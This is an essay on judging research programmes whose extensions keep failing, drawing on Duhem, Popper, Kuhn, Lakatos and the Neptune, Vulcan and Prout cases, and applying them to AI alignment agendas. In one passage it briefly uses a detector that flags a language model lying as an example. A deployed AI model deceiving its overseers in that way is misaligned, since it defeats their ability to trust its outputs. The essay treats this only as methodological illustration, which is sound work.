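# Judging Progress in Research Programmes Whose Extensions Repeatedly Fail

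## What a failed prediction does and does not refute

A research programme is a series of theories or methods that share central commitments and that researchers develop over years or decades. Newtonian physics is the usual example. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, gave the term its place in philosophy. He noticed that scientists often keep a theory's central ideas through a long run of failures and change only the assumptions around them. Sometimes this works very well. At other times, repeated attempts fail, the researchers carry on, and it becomes hard to tell whether they are patient or stubborn. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how to tell the difference. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers now have the same problem, because several of their lines of work have disappointed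 them more than once.

Two episodes from nineteenth-century astronomy show the difficulty. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made the same repair to the same theory in both, but it worked in only one.

### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Within a few decades astronomers knew that the planet was not following the path they had calculated from Isaac Newton's theory of gravity. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, puts the errors in the 1840s at roughly 50 to 100 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the errors were small, but they were too large for astronomers to attribute to careless observation.

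Astronomers proposed several explanations. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of Uranus's motion, suspected the oldest observations were wrong, until new observations also began to drift from his tables. Others suggested that a comet had struck the planet, that a thin medium was slowing it down, or that it had a massive moon. None of these fitted the record. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course.

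Le Verrier took up the problem in 1845. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) follows the work through his own papers. Le Verrier recalculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, rechecked the old observations, and still found an error. He would consider changing the law of gravitation only as a last resort, because astronomers had blamed it for unexplained motions before and closer study had always proved them wrong. So he assumed there was a planet beyond Uranus, calculated its position from the errors, and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, 52 arcminutes (a little under one degree) from the place Le Verrier had given.

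Le Verrier's prediction succeeded even though he got the new planet's distance wrong. He had started from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, and it misled him. He put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and said the figure could not be lower than 35. The true figure is about 30. Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, called the discovery a "happy accident". Krajnović thinks this too harsh, because the calculated orbit, though wrong as a whole, was close to the real one in the years that mattered.

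Le Verrier then went back to Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly round the Sun. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) gives the observed movement as about 5,599 arcseconds a century. About 5,026 arcseconds come from a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis, which shifts the reference point for the measurement, and the pull of the other planets accounts for most of the rest. About 43 arcseconds a century remain, less than one per cent of the total. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* gives Le Verrier's 1859 estimate of this remainder as 38 arcseconds and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb's 1882 estimate as 42.95.

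Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, or at least a belt of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. In 1859 an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, announced that he had seen such a planet, and the press named it Vulcan. Nobody confirmed the sighting. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) describes a long hunt by professionals and amateurs, some of whom believed for a time that they had seen the planet cross the Sun. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) records that Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced that Vulcan existed.

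Other astronomers tried the remedy Le Verrier had kept for last, changing Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Asaph Hall showed that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would produce Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, but he could get that exponent only by fitting it to Mercury's orbit. In 1915, Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity provided the explanation that lasted. It replaced Newton's account of gravity altogether and yields 43 arcseconds a century with no number adjusted to fit. *Tests of General Relativity* (2017) compares this with the astronomers' estimate at the time, 45 ± 5 arcseconds.

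### Duhem's argument

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, from the early 1900s, that a physicist can never test a hypothesis on its own. Philosophers usually start with his argument when they explain why one failure could leave Newton's theory standing, and even strengthen it, while a similar but smaller one turned out to count against it.

Newton's theory consists of three laws of motion and a law of gravitation. Nobody can calculate from these four laws alone where Uranus will be tonight. An astronomer also has to assume how many planets there are, how heavy they are, and that no force except gravity acts on them. Each of these is an auxiliary hypothesis: an assumption that someone must add to a theory before it yields a testable prediction. If T stands for the theory, A for all the auxiliary hypotheses together and O for the predicted observation,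 the inference from a failed prediction runs:

(T ∧ A) → O, ¬O ⊢ ¬(T ∧ A), which is the same as ¬T ∨ ¬A.

Suppose a theory and its auxiliary hypotheses together imply that astronomers will observe O. If they do not observe O, then the theory or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is false, but logic alone does not show which. A result that conflicts with what the theory and its current auxiliary hypotheses predict is called an anomaly. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, illustrates this with Uranus and Mercury. The two anomalies looked alike, but the false assumption was an auxiliary hypothesis about the number of planets in the case of Uranus, and the theory itself in the case of Mercury.

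Duhem compared a physicist with a failed prediction to a doctor, who has to guess the seat of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one. In one of Duhem's examples, from optics, Otto Wiener set out to refute Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Wiener derived a pattern of light and dark bands from that claim, and when the bands did not appear he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that a physicist who measured brightness by potential energy instead could keep Neumann's claim and accept Wiener's result.

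Even the statement that the prediction failed can be challenged, as Bouvard's doubts about the old observations of Uranus show. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines a radio telescope whose readings contradict the best theory of gravity. Astronomers could give up the theory or decide that they had misunderstood how radio telescopes work. Gillies limits this argument, however. Johannes Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses depends little on other assumptions, so a long series of positions that fit no ellipse would surely refute it. Duhem's point applies most strongly to general theories far removed from observation, and research programmes tend to form around such theories.

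Duhem thought physicists should decide what to change by using "good sense", a trained judgement that goes beyond logic. He described how Jean-Baptiste Biot kept repairing the theory that light consists of particles, while Augustin Fresnel produced experiment after experiment in favour of waves. Biot gave up once Léon Foucault had shown that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Biot could logically have repaired the theory again, but Duhem thought further resistance would have been unreasonable. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that both camps in a quarrel usually claim to have it. According to Milena Ivanova, he thought nobody could give a rule for when to make the radical change and when to make the cautious one.

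Duhem's own record gives little reason to trust good sense as a guide. He had written that the law of gravity was provisional and that physicists would have to keep modifying it. Yet Gillies recounts that in 1915 Duhem published a wartime booklet dismissing Einstein's relativity as an aberration of the German mind.

### Popper and Kuhn

Karl Popper, under whom Lakatos first worked in London, wanted a firmer standard than good sense. He held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it, and that an honest scientist says in advance which results would make him give it up. When such a result arrives and survives checking, the scientist should drop the theory. He should not rescue it by "introducing ad hoc some auxiliary assumption", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). A repair is ad hoc when scientists adopt it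 only to cancel a failed prediction and can derive nothing new from it to test. If Le Verrier had answered the failed searches by saying that Vulcan was made of perfectly transparent matter, which no telescope could detect, his repair would have been ad hoc. Popper knew Duhem's argument and accepted that no disproof is ever conclusive. He treated the rejection of a refuted theory as a rule that scientists should adopt, not as something logic forces on them.

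Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, thought that scientists neither follow such a rule nor should. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he described long periods of "normal science", in which the members of a field share a paradigm. This consists of a body of theory, along with standards and model solutions that they learn as students. They spend their days solving puzzles within the paradigm, and when they fail, they normally blame themselves or their instruments rather than the paradigm. They set stubborn anomalies aside, much as astronomers did with Mercury. The field enters a crisis only when serious anomalies persist and its members lose confidence in the paradigm, and it may then adopt a new one. Lakatos complained that this turned scientific change into a kind of religious conversion. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reads Kuhn more kindly in *Lecture 14*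 (2020), from a university course on the nature of science. He takes Kuhn to see science as a very well-organised way to explore the world, in which even the disorder of a revolution is useful.

Neither Popper nor Kuhn says when repeated repair becomes unreasonable. Popper's rule, applied strictly, rejects theories too early. Astronomers would have had to drop Newton's theory over Uranus in 1845, a year before it led them to Neptune. Lakatos added that refuting a theory and rejecting it are different acts. Even if Mercury's orbit had refuted Newton's theory, it took Einstein's theory to make physicists reject it. A looser version of Popper's rule, which forbids only ad hoc repairs, hardly ever applies. Vulcan was not ad hoc, since anyone with a telescope could look for it, and neither was the belt of small bodies. A programme could try a dozen testable repairs, all of which fail, without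 breaking the rule. Kuhn describes how scientists lose faith in a paradigm, but he does not say how many anomalies, or how many years of them, should be enough, so his account does not help anyone judge whether a field has lost faith too soon or too late.

### Three questions, and why they arise for AI alignment

Part of the confusion comes from running together three questions that need separate answers.

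One question is which ideas belong to the programme's core and which are extensions. The core (Lakatos's "hard core") is what researchers keep through every revision. An extension is a revisable addition that applies the core to particular cases. For Le Verrier the distinction was clear enough, since the laws of motion and gravitation were the core and the list of planets was an extension. Hall's exponent is harder to classify because he changed the law of gravitation itself but kept almost all of it.

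Whether a repair counts as progress depends partly on what researchers find when they act on it. Neptune and Vulcan were equally good repairs on paper, but astronomers who acted on the Neptune hypothesis found an unknown planet, while those who acted on the Vulcan hypothesis spent decades on false sightings. Lakatos based his distinction between "progressive" and "degenerating" programmes on contrasts of this kind.

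Judging whether a programme is progressing does not settle when to continue it and when to stop. By 1880 the Newtonian treatment of Mercury had plainly stalled, but Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory, which worked almost everywhere else and had no serious rival yet. In 1846 Le Verrier trusted gravitation because its critics had always been wrong before. The discovery of Neptune made that reason stronger, if anything, but it still misled him about Mercury.

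An alignment agenda is a line of research meant to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. In one such agenda, mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a neural network's internals to work out how it arrives at its outputs. In another, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge.

The same questions arise for these agendas because their central ideas, too, can be tested only together with other assumptions. Suppose researchers build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags when the model is lying, and suppose it fails on a new model. The core idea, that models represent things like lying in a form people can read, may be false. But the detector also depended on the auxiliary hypotheses that the training examples contained real lies, that the researchers looked in the right part of the network, and that what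 held for a small model would hold for a larger one. Any of these could be wrong. The researchers can change one and try again, and they can keep doing this indefinitely without making a logical error.

Alignment researchers have much less time than astronomers had to find out whether a failed prediction comes from something they overlooked or from a flaw in the theory itself. Fifty-six years passed between Le Verrier's figure for Mercury and Einstein's explanation, and the error of 43 arcseconds a century harmed nobody in the meantime. Alignment researchers want methods that work on systems companies are already building and selling.

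## How a theory's core is told apart from its extensions

Asaph Hall tried to repair Newton's theory by changing the exponent in the law of gravitation from 2 to 2.00000016. His change is a good test of what people mean by a theory's core. If the exact form of the law belongs to the core, Hall proposed a new theory that closely resembled Newton's. If it is an extension, his change was much like Le Verrier's addition of a planet. Philosophers have drawn the line between core and extension in at least four ways, and they disagree about which side Hall's change falls on.

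To judge a programme that is still running, people need to be able to name its core in advance, because a core identified only after the programme has succeeded or failed can't help them decide whether to continue. They also need some way to prevent the core from being quietly redefined. If physicists could change what they meant by "gravitation" each time a prediction failed, the core would survive any result, and nobody would learn anything from its survival.

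### A core that scientists decide to protect

Lakatos argues in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that a core exists because scientists decide to protect it. Newtonians agreed, in effect, never to blame the three laws of motion or the law of gravitation for a failed prediction. Of the two options in Duhem's argument, rejecting the theory (¬T) or rejecting an auxiliary hypothesis (¬A), they always chose the second. Lakatos called this rule the negative heuristic. The auxiliary hypotheses form the protective belt, and scientists may adjust or replace any of them. Nothing in the logical form of Newton's laws makes them the core, and they are "irrefutable" only in the sense that Newtonians refused to count anything as a refutation.

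In his lectures, Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian keeps the core of his theory and changes the belt, first by adding a small unseen planet. When no telescope finds this second planet, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and he sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds nothing, he questions the theory behind its instruments. He is now starting on his fourth theory, counting the original, and all four have the same core.

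The belt includes theories about measurement as well as claims about planets. On 1 September 1694, while working on the Moon's motion, Newton visited John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, and told him to reinterpret some observations that contradicted Newton's theory. He also taught Flamsteed a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his figures. Lakatos suspects that these corrections, from a man who admitted he made no observations himself, helped cause the bitter quarrel between the two.

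The negative heuristic only covers what scientists should leave alone, while the positive heuristic is the programme's own guidance on which extensions to make and in what order. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed Sun. This conflicted with his own third law, since the planet must pull on the Sun as well, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets but ignored the pull between them. Next he replaced the points with balls, because a point with mass would be infinitely dense. He went on to add spin, the pull between planets, and planets that bulge.

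Newton made most of these changes before any observation forced him to. He knew that the early models were false and roughly how he would replace them. Lakatos thinks scientists in a strong programme can rationally ignore many anomalies for this reason, because they expect their current model to fail and already have plans for the next one. Lakatos also attributes the long delay before Newton published the *Principia* to the mathematics of balls. In the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's earlier account, Newton put his manuscript in a drawer because it disagreed with the accepted size of the Earth, and took it out again only after a French expedition had corrected the figure.

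Lakatos kept the positive heuristic separate from the core because scientists hold it more loosely. He summed up Newton's heuristic as the idea that planets are "essentially gravitating spinning-tops of roughly spherical shape". Nobody insisted on this, since planets also have electrical and magnetic properties that may affect their motion. Scientists can revise the heuristic without leaving the programme, and doing so sometimes revives a failing programme.

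Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, sides with the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who had pointed out that some Newtonians did propose changes to the law of gravitation. Alexis Clairaut, for example, had made no decision to protect the law. In 1747 he announced that it needed an extra term, because his calculations gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. He withdrew the proposal in 1749, after he had carried the calculation further and the discrepancy had disappeared.

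Allan suggests a less dogmatic reason why the law lasted. Newtonians could understand the inverse square from geometry. Anything that spreads out evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so it weakens in the same proportion. Physicists already knew that light and radiant heat behave this way, and they later found the same pattern in electricity and magnetism. Changing the exponent would have meant giving up this explanation. This seems right, and since no geometry produces Hall's exponent of 2.00000016, it accounts for the oddness of his proposal better than a rule against changing the core does.

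The core is harder to name in advance on this account than the Newtonian example suggests. Lakatos said that a core develops slowly, by trial and error, and according to Allan, he admitted that historians can reconstruct it only with hindsight. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without clear rules for doing this, historians can select whatever suits their story.

Niels Bohr's model of the atom is a partial exception. Lakatos takes its core from five postulates that Bohr published in 1913. According to one, an atom emits energy only when it passes between stable states. Another links the energy E of the emitted light to its frequency ν by E = hν, where h is Planck's constant. The fifth gives every electron in an atom's permanent state an angular momentum of exactly h/2π. Within about ten years, Arnold Sommerfeld had added elliptical orbits and Bohr had assigned larger angular momenta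 to the outer electrons, yet physicists still treated the work as Bohr's programme. So Bohr could name a core at the start, but he included too much in it.

### Cores, applications and trees of laws

A group of logicians tried to define the core precisely enough to remove this vagueness. Philosophers call them structuralists because they treat a theory as a family of mathematical structures rather than a list of statements. Joseph Sneed began the work in *The Logical Structure of Mathematical Physics* (1971), and Wolfgang Stegmüller used it to defend Kuhn's picture of science. Wolfgang Balzer, Ulises Moulines and Sneed gave the fullest version in *An Architectonic for Science* (1987).

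In its simplest form, a theory is a pair ⟨K, I⟩, where K is the core and I is the set of intended applications, the real systems that scientists want the theory to cover. For Newtonian mechanics, I includes the solar system, the tides and pendulums. The core has four parts, K = ⟨Mp, Mpp, M, C⟩:

- Mp, the potential models, are all the systems that someone could describe in the theory's vocabulary, whether or not they obey its laws. In mechanics these are particles with positions over time, masses and forces.
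- Mpp, the partial potential models, are the same systems without the theory's own special terms. In mechanics only the positions over time remain.
- M, the models, are the members of Mp that obey the basic law. In mechanics this is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration (f = ma).
- C, the constraints, tie different systems together. The Earth must have the same mass when an astronomer calculates the Moon's path as when he calculates that of Mars.

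Force and mass are the "special terms" here because nobody can define them without using mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in Physics* describes the apparent circle that results, in which the laws get their content from the concepts but also, as a group, introduce them. Sneed avoided this circle by stating the theory's claim about the world without presupposing any values for force and mass. The claim is that scientists *can* assign masses and forces to all the systems in I so that each one obeys the law and all of them together satisfy the constraints. In symbols, I ∈ r(Pow(M) ∩ C), where Pow(M) is the set of all subsets of M, and r removes the assigned masses and forces.

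On its own, this claim excludes very little. Any smooth path, however strange, obeys f = ma if we choose a mass and define the force as that mass times the acceleration at each moment. To get a prediction, a physicist has to say what the forces are, and the structuralists call this step specialisation. A theory ⟨K′, I′⟩ specialises ⟨K, I⟩ if it keeps the same vocabulary, adds laws so that M′ ⊆ M, keeps or tightens the constraints so that C′ ⊆ C, and covers some or all of the same applications so that I′ ⊆ I.

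Specialisations form a tree, which the structuralists call a theory-net. In mechanics, f = ma is at the top. One branch covers forces that depend on distance and divides into gravitation, f = Gm₁m₂/r², and the elastic force of a spring, f = −kx. Another covers forces that depend on speed, such as air resistance. Each lower law adds something that does not follow from the laws above it.

Stegmüller concluded that a failed specialisation does not refute the core. If a particular force law gives the wrong path, that law does not fit that system, and a physicist can try another. The theory's structure puts no limit on the number of laws he might try, so no run of failures can prove that none would work. Stegmüller therefore thought it reasonable for the scientists Kuhn described to blame their own ingenuity and keep the theory.

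Lakatos counted gravitation as part of the core, but the structuralists treat it as a branch. On their account, Hall changed an extension, even though most people would call the law he changed central to Newton's astronomy. The structuralists can also explain exactly why Einstein's change was different. He changed the vocabulary of space, time and mass, so his systems no longer belong to Newton's Mp.

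Stegmüller's argument is valid, but it gives only limited support to a failing programme. The core of mechanics is safe from refutation because it makes almost no claim by itself. Astronomers cared about its extension to gravitation because they could use it to work out where to look in the sky. If every extension failed, the core would remain unrefuted but would be useless.

Even a precisely defined core can be shielded from refutation, because the structuralists let scientists withdraw an application that doesn't fit. Newton had hoped to explain light by the motion of particles. When physicists came to prefer waves, they took light off the list of things that particle mechanics should explain and did not count mechanics as refuted. That was sensible, because they had learned something about light. But a group that keeps removing its failures from the intended applications I can keep the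 core K intact forever. Stegmüller's partial answer was that every theory has some standard examples that its holders cannot withdraw without giving up the theory, as the solar system was for Newtonians.

In principle, nobody can redefine a structuralist core unnoticed, since any change to M is visible. But the method suits theories that are already mature and mathematical, and few young programmes can state their Mp. Even mechanics may have several local centres instead of a single law at the top of a neat tree, if the philosopher Mark Wilson is right that classical physics is a set of patches loosely joined into what he calls a façade. *Taming Conceptual Wanderings* (De Benedetto 2021) recasts Wilson's picture in structuralist terms, but has to give up the hierarchy and weaken the specialisation relation to do so.

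### Traditions that change at the centre

Both accounts so far assume that some part of a theory stays fixed. *Research programs*, an entry in PhilPapers' guide to philosophical literature, gives the usual summary of Lakatos, in which the core "is not open to modification". The philosopher Larry Laudan thought this was historically inaccurate. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he replaced the research programme with the research tradition, a set of general assumptions about what exists in a field and how to study it. He agreed that scientists treat some assumptions as untouchable at any given time, but he thought that which assumptions they treat this way changes over time.

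Newton, for example, held that space exists independently of the bodies in it, and that true motion is motion through this absolute space. By the late nineteenth century, physicists such as Ernst Mach had rejected the idea, and others had shown how to state the laws of motion without it. Physicists went on teaching Newton's laws and using them to calculate planetary paths. If absolute space was in the core in 1700, then Newtonian mechanics survived a change to its core. Saying that absolute space was never in the core would overlook how much Newton thought it mattered, and would rely on knowing what later physicists managed to do without.

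According to Laudan, a tradition holds together because scientists keep most of its assumptions at each step. When anomalies pile up, they may find that changing one or two central assumptions resolves them and leaves nearly everything else in place. They then reasonably see themselves as working in the same tradition.

But small changes can eventually replace a tradition's whole core. If a tradition has ten central assumptions and its members replace a different one every ten years, they keep nine-tenths of the core at each step, yet none of the original assumptions is left after a century. On Laudan's account this is still one tradition, so its members can save it from any failure by redefining it slowly enough. Laudan could accept this because he rated traditions by how well they solve problems and separated accepting a theory from working on it. It remains a problem for anyone who wants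 to know whether a particular idea has failed.

He does, however, give a workable way to name the core in advance, which is to ask a tradition's members which assumptions they would refuse to give up today, and to date the list. The tradition does not have to keep those assumptions forever.

### Degrees of entrenchment

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology at the University of Chicago, noted that some features appear early in an embryo's development and that many later features depend on them. A mutation that alters an early feature usually damages everything built on it, so evolution tends to conserve such features. Wimsatt called this dependence generative entrenchment and extended the idea to machines, institutions and scientific theories. On this account, the core of a research programme is whatever most of its other parts depend on.

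This turns being core into a matter of degree. A crude measure for an item x in a programme with n items is

E(x) = (number of other items that someone would have to rework if x changed) / (n − 1).

An item's centrality can be scored as the share of other items that physicists would have to rework if it changed. This example uses eight items from nineteenth-century astronomy and physics: the second law of motion, the law of gravitation, the masses of the planets, the list of known planets, the tables of planetary motion, the predicted returns of comets, the theory of tides and the theory of vibrating springs. The second law scores 6/7, because changing it would affect everything except the list of planets. The law of gravitation scores 4/7, since the theory of springs does not depend on it. The list of planets scores 2/7, because it affects only the tables and the comets. On these scores,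 the second law is more central than gravitation, as the structuralists would say, but gravitation is still well above the list of planets, as Lakatos would say. The exact scores depend on how one divides up the items, so only the order deserves much trust.

Entrenchment explains why scientists hesitate to change a core, even if they never made a decision about it. Hall changed the exponent in the law of gravity to account for Mercury's orbit, but the change also affected the predicted orbit of the Moon. If gravity weakens as 1/r^(2+δ), the nearest point of a nearly circular orbit moves forward by about 180° × δ on each revolution. With δ = 0.00000016, this is 0.104 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, which gives the 43 arcseconds Hall needed. But the Moon goes round the Earth about 1,340 times a century, so the same exponent adds roughly 140 arcseconds to the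 turning of its orbit. In 1903 Ernest Brown showed that the Moon's observed motion ruled out an addition of that size.

People can estimate entrenchment while a programme is running, without relying on what its members claim to believe. The measure also makes quiet redefinition easier to notice, because changing an entrenched term forces people to revise the work that depends on it. But it also picks out items that nobody would call core. For example, almost every astronomical measurement depends on a catalogue of star positions and a theory of how air bends light, so both are deeply entrenched. Yet an astronomer could replace either one without abandoning Newton's theory. Entrenchment measures how much work people would have to revise after a change, which can be a lot even when the programme's central idea stays intact.

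### Prout's hypothesis and the meaning of "pure element"

None of these accounts fully settles when a redefinition is legitimate, though some cases are easy. Descartes wanted the Earth to go round the Sun without contradicting the Church's teaching that it does not move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined motion as motion relative to the matter next to a body. A fluid carries the Earth round the Sun, but the Earth stays still relative to the fluid and so does not "move". Similarly, his later followers, who believed that bodies can act on one another only by pushing, redescribed Newton's attraction in terms of pushes. Lakatos dismisses this as merely linguistic because it yielded no new predictions.

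The extreme case comes from mathematics. Euler's formula states that V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces. An ordinary cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender of the formula can rule that the hollow cube is not a proper polyhedron, and do the same with the next exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ends up claiming only that the formula holds for every polyhedron for which it holds.

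Prout's hypothesis is a harder case, because the redefinition that saved it was also a real discovery. In 1815 William Prout proposed in an anonymous paper that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's, because all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms. Chlorine was a serious anomaly, since chemists measured its weight as about 35.5. Prout's supporters answered that the samples were impure, and spent decades improving purification methods. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had made some of the best measurements, gave up on the hypothesis and declared it baseless. Jean de Marignac replied that Stas's experiments were exact, but that imperfect methods might still account for the differences.

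Lakatos points out that "this is pure chlorine" was a theoretical claim, because a chemist who had put a gas through every known purifying procedure assumed that whatever remained was a single element. By 1886 William Crookes suspected that some atomic weights were only averages, but his new theories of separation turned out to be false. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy's research on radioactivity showed that atoms of one element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine, for example, is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37. Soddy compared the earlier chemists' careful results to the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty.

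Before this discovery, a pure element was a substance that chemists could not separate further. Afterwards, for the purposes of Prout's law, it had to be a collection of atoms of one weight, which only physical methods could isolate. Prout was wrong under the old definition, because chlorine was a pure element and weighed 35.5, but he was nearly right under the new one. Soddy nevertheless claimed continuity, writing in 1932 that Prout's hypothesis had, after a century of apparent disproofs, become the cornerstone of the modern theory of the atom. Lakatos agrees, calling the change a "concept-stretching expansion" of the programme, which he says there was never a rational reason to abandon.

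That verdict is too generous. The numerical law is false even for single kinds of atom. A chlorine atom of the lighter kind weighs about 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom, not 35 times, because particles lose a little mass when they bind together in a nucleus. Atoms are also not made of hydrogen. In the 1920s physicists thought that nuclei consisted of protons and electrons, the ingredients of hydrogen, so Soddy's claim looked better then than it did after James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. The broader idea that all atoms are built from a few common units has survived, and Soddy was right about it, but Prout's supporters had spent the century defending the numerical law. They also did not produce the redefinition. Lakatos concedes that the redefinition was a by-product of a distant programme, and that Prout's supporters had never thought of trying physical methods of separation,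 such as powerful centrifuges.

Lakatos's account of what Prout believed relies partly on hindsight. In the main text of *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Prout knows about the anomalies and blames impure samples. Lakatos acknowledges in a footnote that Prout actually denied there were any anomalies and put the weight of chlorine at exactly 36. He openly called his version a rational reconstruction, but it is not evidence that anyone in 1815 could have stated the core it describes.

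Soddy's redefinition of "pure element" committed him and others to the existence of separable kinds of chlorine, which experimenters could look for, whereas Descartes's definition of motion gave astronomers nothing to look for. So a redefinition can be good science even when the accompanying claim of continuity is doubtful, and a fair judge would record the two separately.

### How to state a core

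The members of a programme can guard against most of these problems by writing down its core before the next result arrives. To identify it, they can ask themselves what they would have to give up before they agreed that they were working on a different programme. A workable version of this procedure has five steps.

1. Write down the problem that the programme is meant to solve, along with its central claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Lakatos's complaint about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. People can keep every central claim and still lose sight of the problem.
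2. Say how to apply each important term. "Pure element" would have needed a test, such as "no chemical method separates it further", and a few standard examples.
3. Go through the claims one at a time and ask members, separately, whether they would still call it the same programme if that claim turned out false and everything else stayed. Claims that nearly everyone would refuse to drop are the core. Where members disagree, record the disagreement.
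4. Compare the answers with what the work depends on. If members call a claim optional but most of their results would collapse without it, they should explain why. They should also check that the core, together with at least one named extension, rules something out.
5. Date the list and keep the old versions. Anyone who later changes a central claim or the meaning of a term should say what the earlier version implied, whether it failed, and what the new version implies instead.

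The members' answers will contain mistakes, as Bohr's list did, but a dated list is still useful because others can see what changed and when. The procedure will also produce some borderline cases, and it is better to record these than to settle them by definition.

Astronomers in 1845 would probably have agreed that someone who added a planet or corrected the mass of one was still doing Newtonian astronomy, and that someone who gave up attraction between bodies was not. They might well have disagreed about someone who changed the exponent in the law of gravitation. Clairaut had once proposed altering the law and remained a leading Newtonian, while Le Verrier would alter it only as a last resort. A later astronomer could have used these judgments to class Vulcan as an extension and Einstein's theory as a departure. Hall's exponent would have been among the claims on which astronomers had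 disagreed from the start.

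## Lakatos's criteria for progressive and degenerating programmes

Once the members of a programme have written down its core, they can ask whether the changes they make around it are progress. Lakatos thought this depends on what each change allows them to predict. Le Verrier could have explained away the errors in Uranus's predicted path in many ways, but he chose an explanation that let him calculate where Galle should point his telescope.

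### The two conditions

Lakatos rates a series of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each one has the form Tᵢ = C ∧ Bᵢ, where C is the core, which stays the same, and Bᵢ is the current set of extensions. In his 1968 paper, Lakatos calls the move from one theory to the next a problem-shift, because every theory faces anomalies and a new theory leaves scientists with a different set of them. He sets two conditions:

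- A shift is theoretically progressive if each new theory has more empirical content than the one before. This means that it rules out more observable states of affairs, and so predicts something new.
- A shift is empirically progressive if observation confirms some of these new predictions.

A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it fails either. It can therefore degenerate because its revisions yield no new predictions, or because the new predictions keep turning out false. Scientists can check the theoretical condition as soon as someone proposes a revision, but they may have to wait decades to check the empirical one.

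Whether a theory has "more empirical content" than its predecessor is easier to judge by comparing the questions they answer than by comparing the observations they rule out. Le Verrier's theory with eight planets did not rule out everything that the theory with seven ruled out, since it allowed positions of Uranus that the older theory excluded. Astronomers could use either theory to work out where Uranus would be, but only the one with eight planets gave them the position of an undiscovered planet. Comparing questions is still rough when each theory answers some that the other doesn't.

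Lakatos also used these conditions to separate three kinds of ad hoc repair. The first adds no new predictions, like the transparent Vulcan that no telescope could detect. The second adds new predictions, but none of them succeeds. Le Verrier's actual proposal of Vulcan was of this kind, although Popper's rule would have allowed it. The third predicts something new, and even succeeds, but has no connection with the programme's positive heuristic. Lakatos counted such repairs as ad hoc because he did not want a string of lucky fits, with no common idea behind them, to pass for a good research programme. In October 1900, for example, Max Planck found a formula for the radiation from a hot body by interpolating between two formulas that each worked for part of the spectrum. It fitted the latest measurements very well, but Planck had no physical reason for it until he derived it that December.

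Lakatos was more lenient than Popper about open exceptions. Newtonians may say that all bodies obey their theory except seventeen, as long as they treat the seventeen as unsolved problems and their latest theory explains at least some anomalies that the previous one did not.

A current dispute in quantum physics gives an example of failing the theoretical condition. Bell's inequality limits how strongly measurements on two distant particles can be correlated if three assumptions hold. Experiments violate the limit, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. The usual response is to give up one of the two assumptions that exclude influences between the distant measurements. Superdeterminists instead give up the assumption that the settings of the measuring devices are statistically independent of the particles' hidden properties. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers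 of Science*, notes that the physicists who proposed two superdeterministic models admit that the models yield no new predictions. Kitajima applies Lakatos's criteria, among others, and finds that the usual response does better. But Kitajima suggests that superdeterminists might still make progress if they assumed only a partial dependence between the settings and the hidden properties and measured how large it was.

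Lakatos's conditions also gave him an answer to Duhem, who had left scientists to decide by good sense which theory to change. Suppose a theory of gravity conflicts with the theory behind a telescope. Lakatos tells scientists to try replacing one, then the other, then possibly both, and to keep whichever combination brings the largest increase in confirmed content. This rule is more definite than good sense, but scientists can apply it only after trying the alternatives. Le Verrier could not have used it in 1859 to decide whether to add a planet or change the law of gravitation.

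### Progress through refuted theories

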